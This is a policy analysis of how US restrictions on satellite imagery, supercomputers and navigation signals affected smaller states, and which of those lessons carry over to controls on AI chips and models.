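Brothers (2020), in *Kyl-Bingaman Update*, reports that officials approached 16 satellite operators and resellers two years after an earlier check. Five sold images of Israel with a resolution finer than 2 metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. The officials then obtained and measured 12 sample images, the sharpest of which had a resolution of 40 centimetres. American resellers were among the possible sources, because the law restricts companies with satellite licences but not resellers of foreign images.

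In July 2020 the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* changed the resolution limit for American satellite images of Israel from 2 metres to 0.4, which allowed 25 times as many pixels for the same building. An Israeli defence official warned that armed groups could use the sharper images to pick targets. By the department's test, however, those groups could already have bought such images from non-U.S. sources.

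For two decades, the US government protected Israel, a smaller state, by withholding detailed pictures of it from everyone else. No other country got this treatment. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out to NPR (2023) that the restriction doesn't even cover the United States. Israel had this advantage because of its supporters in Congress, and it left Palestinians and others who wanted to document events there with blurrier pictures. The condition was still in the regulations in August 2026.

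### Ukraine's suspension in March 2025

Ukraine got many of its images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), an American government portal hosted by Maxar. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, buys the commercial images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shares them through the portal with the US armed forces and more than 55 partner countries.

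On 5 March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine to push it into negotiations with Russia. Ukrainian forces lost access to Maxar images on the portal the next day, a military source told ABC News (Seyler 2025). American and Ukrainian negotiators reached an agreement in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, and Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) reports that users were regaining access on 12 March, about six days after losing it.

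Reports differ on how much satellite imagery the United States cut off. Euromaidan Press says that the State Department barred all American companies from supplying satellite data to Ukraine. But several industry sources told Breaking Defense that Ukraine could still buy from companies directly, and Maxar said on the record that its other customer programmes had not changed. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025* (Harward, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a daily report from the Institute for the Study of War, also says that Ukraine could reportedly still use images bought through its own accounts. The narrower account, that Ukraine lost only the images the American government had paid for, is better supported.

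### Ukraine's substitutes

Direct purchases were legal but expensive, and a government at war could not quickly replace a free service with a paid one on the same scale.

Ukraine's best independent source was ICEYE, a Finnish company with a fleet of small radar satellites. In August 2022 a Ukrainian charity, the Serhii Prytula Foundation, used donations to buy the government one of the satellites and a year's access to the rest. Germany began paying for further ICEYE images in October 2024, under a contract with the arms maker Rheinmetall. Militarnyi's *ICEYE to Supply Satellite Imagery to NATO Situation Centre* reports that by March 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence had received 5,200 ICEYE images and used over 40% of them for targeting.

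Only 1,000 of those images came from the previous six months, an average of five or six a day. That is enough to monitor selected airfields and depots but not to watch a front of more than 1,000 kilometres. Radar images are also harder to interpret than photographs.

France kept sharing its own intelligence. In late February, before the suspension, the French company Safran.AI had signed a contract to help Ukraine analyse French satellite images. Two Ukrainian officers told Time magazine that other European agencies were trying to help but would need time, and that Europe was unlikely to replace the American contribution fully "any time soon".

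At the front, drones mattered more than satellites. An artilleryman in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukraine held a strip of territory, told the Kyiv Independent (*‘We will adapt’*, 2025) that his drones gave him the intelligence he needed. Several other soldiers and commanders also reported little or no effect.

### Evidence of military harm

Russian forces broke through in Kursk on 8 and 9 March, during the suspension, and many people blamed Washington. Five senior Western and Ukrainian officials and officers told Time that the loss of American intelligence had helped the Russians advance. Soldiers in Kursk told the New York Times that the loss was "especially problematic", according to Meduza's *‘Especially problematic’* (2025).

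The timing of the battle makes it hard to accept the American suspension as the main cause of the Ukrainian withdrawal. OSW, a Polish research institute, reports in *Collapse of Ukrainian defences in Kursk region. Day 1112 of the war* (2025) that Russia had already broken the Ukrainian lines north-west of the town of Sudzha and brought the only supply road under fire before the American decision. OSW leaves open whether the suspension sped up the Russian advance. An analysis in The Insider's *The Kursk gambit* concludes that the suspension did not trigger the withdrawal but did hamper precision strikes with Western rocket artillery. Harward and colleagues could not verify the reported effects.

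None of this evidence separates the effect of losing the images from the effects of other cuts, because Washington stopped weapons deliveries and much of its intelligence sharing in the same week. Ukrainian experts worried most about shorter warning of missile attacks on cities, which resulted from losing alerts from American military satellites and aircraft. Commercial photographs would not have provided those alerts.

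The images probably mattered most for attacks far behind the front, beyond the view of drones there. Oleksii Teplukhin, head of a Ukrainian AI company, told the newsletter The Counteroffensive that attackers need to know not only where an oil depot is, but also what stood there last week and exactly where the most valuable equipment is. Even so, Ukraine hit a refinery more than 800 kilometres from the border during the suspension, and on the night of 11 March it launched its largest drone attack yet. Planners could have used older pictures for both attacks, since buildings stay in place. A six-month suspension would have been much harder for Ukraine to cope with.

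Ukraine kept using American satellite images after the suspension. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that Vantor's images were going straight to soldiers' phones and tablets, sometimes within 15 minutes. The faster service makes the images more useful, so another suspension would do more damage.

### The Iran war of 2026

The next interruption affected far more customers. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026, the American company Planet Labs delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, and then by two weeks. In early April it stopped releasing them indefinitely, backdating the halt to 9 March. Kurdistan24's *Planet Labs Halts High-Resolution Middle East Imagery Amid Ongoing Conflict* (2026) reports that the affected area included all of Iran and the Gulf states. Customers could still get some images if Planet judged the need urgent.

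Washington did this without a public order. Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that Planet told customers the government had asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images, but described its own decision as voluntary. Vantor had begun similar restrictions earlier and attributed them to its own policies. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) notes that the US government is the largest customer of both companies. This makes a request difficult to refuse. The government can also make requests of companies whose licences exempt them from shutter control.

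Officials feared that Iran was using commercial images to find American troops. Iran was also firing missiles at several neighbouring countries, so the restriction may have protected people in the Gulf states, much as the Kyl-Bingaman limit was meant to protect Israelis. But Kevin O'Connell, who once ran the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. If he is right, Iran could keep buying images, while journalists and aid organisations that relied on American companies lost access to them.

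The restrictions spread beyond the places where American troops were at risk. The analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs reported in the New York Times in November that they covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Ballinger needs such images for his own work, so he has a stake in this, but Planet's notice to customers confirms the main point. *"It probably will start a precedent"* quotes Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, who thought that no company had withheld so large a region before. Planet restored some access in July, but access was still partial in November.

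Access to some of Europe's free satellite images was also delayed. The investigative group Bellingcat compared when the Sentinel satellites took pictures with when the public could download them. It found extra delays of about 24 hours for images of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank since 28 March 2026. On 5 November the European Commission confirmed that restrictions existed but would not name the areas. In July an EU text had provided for delays to images of the Gulf of Oman at the request of the United States, and the EU later withdrew the text from its official journal.

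### Renting a view from orbit

The four episodes differ in who lost access and how.

| Period | Images withheld | Who lost them | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2020 | Israel, finer than 2 m | All customers of American operators | Licence condition |
| October 2001 to at least January 2002 | Afghanistan, from Ikonos | Everyone the Pentagon did not approve | Exclusive purchase |
| March 2025 | Images bought by the US government | Ukraine | Closed accounts |
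| From March 2026 | Iran, the Gulf and nearby areas | Most customers | Government request |

A commercial imagery service is very useful to a smaller state even if it can be interrupted. At the $20 per square kilometre that the Pentagon paid in 2001, a government could photograph 1,000 square kilometres of border every week for about $1 million a year. Few smaller states could build and launch a comparable satellite for that, let alone a fleet. Most would have no such images without commercial suppliers, so a temporary loss of service leaves them no worse equipped than they were before the service existed.

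Smaller states that lose access to foreign satellite imagery may be worse off than if they had never relied on it. An army that plans around daily pictures may let its scouts, aircraft or own satellite programme decline. An interruption can also favour one side in a conflict. Russia has its own satellites, so cutting off Ukraine immediately widened the gap between the two enemies. When the United States bought exclusive rights to commercial satellite images of Afghanistan in 2001, no neighbouring state gained an advantage over another, because all of them lost access to the same images.

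Like users of a hosted AI model, satellite imagery customers cannot produce their own replacement if they are cut off from new images. But they keep the images they have already downloaded, so a short interruption does little harm to planning attacks on fixed targets and much more to tracking moving ones.

European governments have responded by paying for a supplier outside American control. Joost Elstak, a vice-president of ICEYE, said in *ICEYE sees role as Europe’s defense space-intelligence linchpin* (Ruitenberg, 2025) that the American halt in March 2025 had underscored the need for one. He was promoting his company's product, but customers seem to agree. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that ICEYE's revenue more than doubled in 2025, to $283 million, and lists Finland, Sweden, Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Netherlands among its government customers or contract partners.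 The company had 64 satellites in orbit by March 2026.

All of those countries are in Europe, and most are rich. A poorer state can combine free Sentinel images with occasional purchases from American, European and Chinese companies. Buying from several suppliers is safer than relying on one, but it doesn't remove the risk. The delays of 2026 show that Washington's requests can affect the supply of European images too, and a Chinese company would have to obey Beijing.

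## Supercomputers and satellite navigation

India began designing its own supercomputers in the late 1980s, after the United States limited which ones it could buy. Europe, China and India later built satellite navigation systems to avoid depending on the American one. The supercomputer case is the closest precedent for AI chips because those restrictions also limited access to computing power.

### CoCom and the first supercomputer controls

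In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, which included most of NATO and later Japan, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods, and they could block each other's sales. From the 1970s the main American aim was to stay at least one generation ahead in militarily useful technology, according to Krige and Daniels. CoCom dissolved in 1994, and its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide on its own exports.

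India was outside the Soviet bloc, so it was affected more by a separate 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, to coordinate their sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that these controls worked until the mid to late 1980s. Supercomputers were large and rare, and they needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so it was hard to buy one in secret and keep it running.

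### Why the thresholds kept rising

From the early 1990s, the US rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like the TPP figure used for AI chips, MTOPS described the hardware's theoretical performance, not how fast it ran real programs. The table shows some of the thresholds from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

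| Year | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1996 | 2,000 | Military and weapons users in India, China, Russia, Pakistan and some other countries |
| 1996 | 7,000 | All other buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in those countries |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years because ordinary computers were improving so fast that a fixed limit soon covered products nobody considered dangerous. By 1993 the 195 MTOPS limit was restricting the sales of American engineering workstation makers. A new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times that limit.

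Manufacturers were also learning to build fast machines by linking many cheap processors. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the US government, concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and less and less effective, according to GAO (1998), the audit office of the US Congress. The 1996 rules, which loosened the controls, used the same figure. Opponents blamed the looser rules when American machines turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and in Chinese research centres with possible military links.

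### The Cray that India could buy

India asked the American company Cray Research for an X-MP/24 supercomputer to forecast the weather. Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a written answer in the upper house of India's parliament, records that the US government would release only the smaller X-MP/14. The minister said that the X-MP/14 met India's needs and used identical processors. The first digit in Cray's numbering is the number of processors, so India got one instead of two.

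Even the smaller machine was a large improvement. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* reports that no computer in India had a peak speed above 10 megaflops (10 million calculations per second on numbers with decimal points). One X-MP processor could reach about 200 megaflops.

The sale came with conditions on use. A March 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, cites Indian press reports that engineers working on a combat aircraft and missiles were turned away when they tried to use the weather service's Cray.

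A second purchase failed altogether. Cray built a $10 million X-MP for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore around 1990, but American officials argued for two years about how to keep it out of nuclear weapons work. *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) reports that Washington wanted Cray staff stationed at the institute to monitor the machine, and that India objected. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

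### PARAM

In August 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a supercomputer within three years. Patnaik attributes the decision to delays in getting the Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could do the work themselves. He puts the budget at 375 million rupees and converts that to $12 million, though at 1988 exchange rates it was nearer $27 million. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* puts the budget at 300 million rupees.

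C-DAC finished a 64-processor prototype in about two years and the full 256-processor machine, the PARAM 8000, in August 1991. Its processors were transputers, chips from the British company Inmos with built-in links to connect them. Geospatial World points out that the US embargo did not cover them because they were British.

Controlling transputers would have been difficult anyway. Goodman, Levin and colleagues report in *High-Performance Computing* that Inmos had sold more than a million of them, while Cray had installed just over 300 of its main machines. Hundreds of the chips would fit in a suitcase. The hardest part of building a large machine from them was writing the software to make them work together. C-DAC spent more than 300 person-years on its first two PARAM models and wrote over a million lines of code; according to Patnaik, "only the chips were imported".

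### How PARAM compared

Intel's Touchstone Delta at the California Institute of Technology was the fastest computer in the world in mid-1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Supercomputer at Caltech Ranks as the World's Fastest*. It also linked hundreds of mass-produced processors. The table's data for the Delta come from TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and its data for PARAM come from Patnaik.

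| | PARAM 8000 | Intel Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 | 512 |
| Peak per processor | 4.25 megaflops | 40 megaflops |
| Peak for the whole machine | About 1,100 megaflops | 20,480 megaflops |
| Measured speed | 100–200 megaflops | 13,900 megaflops |

The Delta's peak speed was about 19 times PARAM's, because it had twice as many processors and each was about nine times as fast. The gap in measured speed was larger, at 70 to 140 times, but this comparison is unfair to PARAM because its speed was measured on practical applications and the Delta's on a standard test that suits such machines well.

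PARAM compared much better with the Cray that India had been trying to buy. Its measured speed was close to the theoretical peak of a one-processor X-MP, and the X-MP would have run below that peak in practice. So by 1991 India had built a machine roughly as powerful as the one the United States had let it buy in 1987, at least for problems that programmers could divide among 256 processors.

The Washington Post went further, reporting that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. This seems to compare theoretical peaks. Halan gives the newer machine, the PARAM 8600, a peak of 6,000 megaflops, which is 28 times 214 megaflops, about the peak of one X-MP processor. Small versions of the PARAM 8600 sustained only about 10 to 20% of their peak. If the largest version sustained the same share, it would have run at three to six times the Cray's peak.

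The Post reported that PARAM had 14 buyers by 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian institutes, and gave its price as $350,000. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*, from the later 1990s, reports 30 machines sold but only four abroad, fewer foreign sales than the Post listed.

### Whether denial helped India

Cray's trade director, Lisa Kjaer, told the Post that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against nuclear proliferation, thought that forcing India to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Both had a position to defend, but their claims are compatible, because the controls delayed India by several years and also gave it a reason to train engineers. C-DAC grew from a small team to 200 scientists and engineers by the end of 1992.

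The case is weaker as an example of independence. India got around the restriction on complete machines by importing components, and it kept importing them. In 1992 C-DAC moved from transputers to Intel's i860, the American chip used in the Delta. Later models used processors from Sun and IBM. Computerworld's *india agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that C-DAC designed its own communications chip but had it made in a factory abroad. In 2026 C-DAC's PARAM Rudra machines still use Intel and Nvidia processors, although India now designs the servers and the network.

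The PARAM line has never come close to the world's fastest supercomputers. In June 2003 the PARAM Padma ranked 169th on the TOP500 list, and the leader, Japan's Earth Simulator, was about 67 times as fast. In June 2026 the best PARAM Rudra ranked 245th, and the leader was more than 300 times as fast. India's fastest machine, Shakti Cloud, ranked 32nd, according to DNA India's *Where does India stand in global supercomputer race*. The leader was only 26 times as fast as Shakti Cloud, which a private company runs on imported Nvidia chips.

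Export controls explain little of this later gap. By 2002 most Indian buyers could import powerful computers without a licence, although sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests restricted some institutions for longer. Money was probably a bigger obstacle. India launched its National Supercomputing Mission in 2015 with 45 billion rupees, then about $700 million, for a network of machines, while a single American supercomputer, El Capitan, cost about $600 million. Financial Express' *How India is building a supercomputer network to beat foreign supply bottlenecks* reports that India's network had 40 machines by September 2026, but together they are slower than Shakti Cloud.

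China has gone further and makes the processors too. Its LineShine supercomputer, which uses Chinese-designed chips, still led the ranking in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Few smaller states could pay for a chip industry on that scale.

India faced a different risk when American suppliers returned. Down To Earth quotes one critic who feared that Indian laboratories would neglect their own projects once they could buy Cray supercomputers, and that the US government would then refuse them the newest models again. C-DAC also lost several important engineers to Silicon Graphics, the American company that had bought Cray.

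### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

The Soviet Union faced much tighter controls than India and had many more scientists, but did worse in computing. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the main cause was the Soviet economy. Soviet agents stole or smuggled much of the technology their government wanted, but factories made poor use of it. Installing new equipment could make managers miss their production quotas. By the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western companies were using newer technology.

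In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry found evidence of similar waste in Soviet archives. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, sometimes outbidding one another. They still conclude that CoCom broadly worked.

Goodman and colleagues, a group of American and Russian specialists, also put much of the blame on Soviet institutions and weak chipmaking. Soviet industry never produced a processor as complex as Intel's 386, which was common in American desktops by 1991. The isolation was also partly self-imposed, because Soviet policy barred computer designers from using Western components.

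*Hard Then, Harder Now* also reports evidence that access to foreign technology mattered. The Pentagon estimated that Soviet theft and smuggling cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to stress the damage. But if the estimate is even roughly right, foreign technology narrowed the gap by several years even though the Soviet Union used it poorly, and stricter enforcement would have left the country further behind.

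The Soviet record therefore shows that a country gains little from getting restricted technology if its companies cannot use it. It doesn't show that denial is harmless. India had a much smaller computer industry, but it could buy mass-produced chips legally and have its engineers focus on connecting them.

### Degraded GPS

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time that radio signals take to reach it:

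distance to a satellite = speed of light × travel time

A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites, three to fix its position and a fourth to correct its own clock. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of a millionth of a second puts the measured distance to a satellite off by about 300 metres.

The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and lets anyone use its civilian signal for free. During the 1990s it deliberately added timing errors to that signal, a practice called selective availability, while American forces used a more accurate encrypted one. Civilian users could expect a position accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. In American measurements at one site, 95% of positions fell within 45 metres of the true location before the change and within 6.3 metres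 afterwards.

Smaller states could already correct most of the error from selective availability in places they controlled. A ground station at a known location compares that location with the GPS signals and broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. A port could afford such a station, so selective availability put its ships at little disadvantage. It was a greater handicap for users far from any station, such as fishing boats at sea.

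In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal in this way. But US forces can still jam that signal over a battlefield while using the encrypted one themselves. Other governments therefore kept worrying about losing GPS in a war.

### Galileo, BeiDou and NavIC

The costs in this table are approximate, and China has not published full accounts.

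| System | Work began | Service | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo (European Union) | 1999 | First global services in 2016 | €10 billion by 2016 |
| BeiDou (China) | 1994 | Regional in 2012, global in 2020 | $10 billion |
| NavIC (India) | 2006 | Seven satellites in orbit by 2016, regional only | $200–350 million |

European governments wanted Galileo to be under civilian control and to win them a share of the market for receivers and services. The Pentagon opposed it at first, partly because its signals could interfere with American plans to jam civilian navigation in wartime, but the two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of the system, until that plan collapsed in 2007 and the EU paid instead.

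China wanted satellite navigation for its armed forces that the United States could not switch off. It had already begun work on its own system, BeiDou, by 1996, when, according to a popular story, it lost track of two missiles near Taiwan because the United States had interfered with GPS. The story rests mainly on an account a retired Chinese officer gave years later. China joined Europe's Galileo project as a paying partner in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive work, which gave it another reason to expand BeiDou.

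Many Indian accounts trace NavIC to the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, when, according to a poorly sourced claim, the United States refused India GPS data. The accounts rarely identify who made the request or who refused it, and they seldom cite a document. Anyone with a receiver could already use the civilian signal without permission, so India would have had to ask for something else, perhaps the encrypted signal. Washington may well have refused that, but this would not mean it had cut off GPS over Kargil. By the time India approved NavIC, seven years after the war, it had also seen Europe and China start their own systems.

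NavIC cost far less than the other two because it covers only India and its surroundings. Imported atomic clocks failed on several of its satellites. India started flying its own clocks in 2023. In 2025, the Indian government told parliament that only four satellites were providing a positioning service, the minimum a receiver needs.

### States without their own system

Most smaller states have no navigation satellites and could not justify the cost of a global system. Even Britain, which lost access to Galileo's encrypted government signal when it left the EU, studied a national system and dropped the idea in 2020. The system would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion.

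Countries such as Kenya and Peru rely on several foreign satellite navigation systems. An ordinary smartphone can use GPS, Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's GLONASS free of charge, and if one system fails, the phone uses the rest. Because the civilian signals are open broadcasts, a provider cannot easily exclude one country's users without affecting others in the same area, whereas a satellite imagery company can close a single customer's account. Civilians in poorer states have therefore gained much of the benefit of the rivalry between the large powers.

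Smaller states' armed forces gain less, because the encrypted military signals are available only to governments that the provider approves. Pakistan has reportedly obtained access to those of BeiDou, China's system, which reduces its dependence on the United States but increases its dependence on China. Using the open signals of several systems also gives little protection against jamming, because they are weak and use similar frequencies, so a single jammer can block them all.

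## Which lessons carry over to compute and which fail

Strong encryption, sharp satellite images and accurate navigation reached most countries in the end, despite American restrictions. India built a supercomputer after the United States limited which ones it could buy. Critics of AI controls often expect compute to follow the same course. Their argument runs:

1. Earlier restrictions did not keep smaller states behind for long.
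2. They failed because certain conditions held, such as cheap copying or foreign suppliers.
3. The same conditions hold for compute.
4. So restrictions on compute will not keep smaller states behind for long either.

The history is less clear-cut. Many foreign users of American browsers waited about five years for strong encryption, and India's state-built PARAM supercomputers never came near the world's fastest. Lists of failed controls also tend to leave out those that worked. Feith's testimony to the US Senate, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), gives the example of the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. The United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep these machines from China, which still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. Feith wants tighter controls, but the research group Epoch AI also finds that the restrictions hold back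 Chinese chipmaking.

The claim that the same conditions hold for compute is weaker still.

### Seven conditions

The table shows which conditions held for the earlier technologies and which held for AI in December 2026. "Partly" means a condition held only for some users, uses or periods.

| Condition | Encryption | Imagery | Super-computers | Navigation | AI chips | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
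|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying costs almost nothing | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A fixed level is good enough | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Other countries supply it | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Barely | Partly | Yes |
| A substitute is affordable | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| One acquisition lasts | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
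| The restricting state's firms lose sales and press for change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Users can share or pool it | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Encryption met all seven conditions, while AI chips fully meet none. Four earlier cases are too few to prove which conditions matter most, but a technology doesn't have to meet them all. Satellite navigation failed to meet three, yet civilians almost everywhere benefited because Europe and China broadcast their signals for free. A state needs at least one workable way around a restriction, and all the ways around restrictions on AI chips are limited.

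### Copying and keeping

Encryption software and the weights of an open-weight model are files, so one copy can be duplicated for users worldwide. A satellite image is also a file, but last week's image doesn't show where a convoy is today. Every supercomputer, navigation satellite and AI chip has to be manufactured. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers. Another developer can train a model to imitate those answers, but that requires chips and a separate training run.

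Some purchases also last much longer than others. A bank can still rely on the AES cipher it adopted when the cipher was new. Pictures of buildings stay useful for months. A supercomputer works for years, and an open-weight model also keeps working, even as better ones appear. But a navigation receiver needs a continuous signal, and a hosted model can't be used without an account.

AI chips keep working for years, but newer ones soon outperform them by a wide margin. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022 and the much faster B200 in late 2024. Epoch AI lists the next generation, Rubin, for the second half of 2026 and another, Feynman, for 2028. According to The Decoder, by January 2026 the B300, an improved version of the B200, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the H100 brought in less than 10%.

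Old chips also use more electricity for the same work. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. By that figure, a state with 10 megawatts to spare could increase its compute more than fivefold by replacing its Blackwell chips with Rubin ones, if it could buy them. A chip restriction can therefore do more harm to a state with a weak electricity grid, provided the state can afford the new chips.

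### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on whether the leaders keep moving. If frontier capability doubles every *d* months, a state that is *L* months behind faces this ratio:

leader's capability ÷ delayed state's capability = 2^(*L*/*d*)

For compute, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts *d* at seven months, with a likely range of six to eight. A test of cyber capability gives nearly the same figure. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best model of early 2026 completed almost six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier:

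*d* = 18 ÷ log₂ 6 ≈ 7 months

The match is probably a coincidence. The attack has a fixed number of steps and the newer model completed more than half of them, so its score cannot double again.

The table shows the ratio at the current pace of growth in compute, and at half that pace.

| Delay | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.2 |
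| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 11 | 3.3 |
| 60 months | 380 | 20 |

Encryption differs from compute because a fixed key length was enough. A Peruvian company that received 128-bit keys five years late was exposed during those years but had no disadvantage afterward, since a competitor with longer keys was no safer in practice. A state that stays five years behind in compute has, at the current pace of growth, about 1/380 of the leader's compute for as long as the delay lasts.

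However, the usefulness of extra compute depends on the task. Some AI tasks resemble encryption in that a model either succeeds or fails, as when it translates a tax form. A state that gets such a model a year late loses only that year of use. In other tasks, such as finding software flaws before an attacker does or planning faster than an enemy, success depends on what the other side has, so a constant delay does harm every year.

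The older technologies fall between these extremes. A ship at sea rarely needs a position more accurate than a few metres. A 1-metre image shows a missing roof but not an aircraft's type. A weather service can forecast with a modest supercomputer, though a faster one allows finer detail.

### Who makes AI chips

By the time the United States eased its limits, dozens of other countries were making encryption products or had their own imaging satellites. The supply of AI chips is far more concentrated at every stage of production.

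Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five major chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All but Huawei are American. Nvidia's chips account for more than 60% of the total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's account for most of the rest. An analyst quoted by The Business Times says cloud providers in Malaysia may spread their future orders over several suppliers. That would make them less dependent on Nvidia, but they would remain as dependent on the US government unless one of the suppliers were Chinese.

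American chip designers depend on factories abroad, especially TSMC's in Taiwan. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC cannot easily catch up, because the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the advanced lithography machines that print circuits. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce comparable machines until after 2030.

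High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, is another bottleneck. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supplied the memory in the 2025 Huawei chip that analysts took apart. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also identifies lithography and memory as China's hardest problems.

Some of these bottlenecks are therefore in smaller states. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that governments use such strengths to negotiate guaranteed access to AI. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have something to bargain with, but Kenya and Peru have nothing comparable in the chip industry.

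India got around the supercomputer controls by linking hundreds of British chips that anyone could buy. Huawei's CloudMatrix system similarly links 384 of the company's own weaker processors through one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a version with 8,192 was due at the end of 2026. Connecting more chips takes more power and adds more parts that can fail. In the largest systems, data travelling between distant chips also passes through shared connections that can become congested. A smaller state could copy the method only if somebody sold it enough chips.

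### Huawei's chips as a substitute

Huawei's most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about a quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That makes its TPP about 8,000, half that of an H100. On 4-bit numbers, which many newer chips use to run models faster, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the Ascend.

The difference in output is larger than the difference in quality:

| Estimated production in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
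|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Feith cites a lower estimate, by the Institute for Progress, of 1 to 2% of American production. Both estimates may overstate Huawei's usable computing power, because its software is less mature and wastes more of each chip's theoretical speed.

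Price is less of an obstacle than supply. Assuming the better version of Huawei's Ascend 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. But the two offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model can produce answers. A state that wants to run models rather than train them would therefore give up less by choosing Huawei. This comparison may be too favorable to Huawei, which raised the chip's price by 60% in 2026 because components were scarce, according to Business Standard's *Huawei set to unveil new AI chips*.

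Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make. The developer DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 of the better Ascend 950s in one data centre in Inner Mongolia. By contrast, *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 chips in August 2026. If all of them were Ascend 950s, they would equal about 1,000 H100s, or a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. The order would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips, after Huawei had spent more than a year looking for foreign buyers without completing a sale.

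Huawei's offer may have been more useful to Egypt as leverage than as hardware. The US State Department began assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Two weeks later, Egypt announced its first large AI data centre, which will use Nvidia technology and start with a $200 million, 20-megawatt phase, according to Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026). Vodafone Business and two other companies will build it, so it is unclear whether Huawei's bid led to the project.

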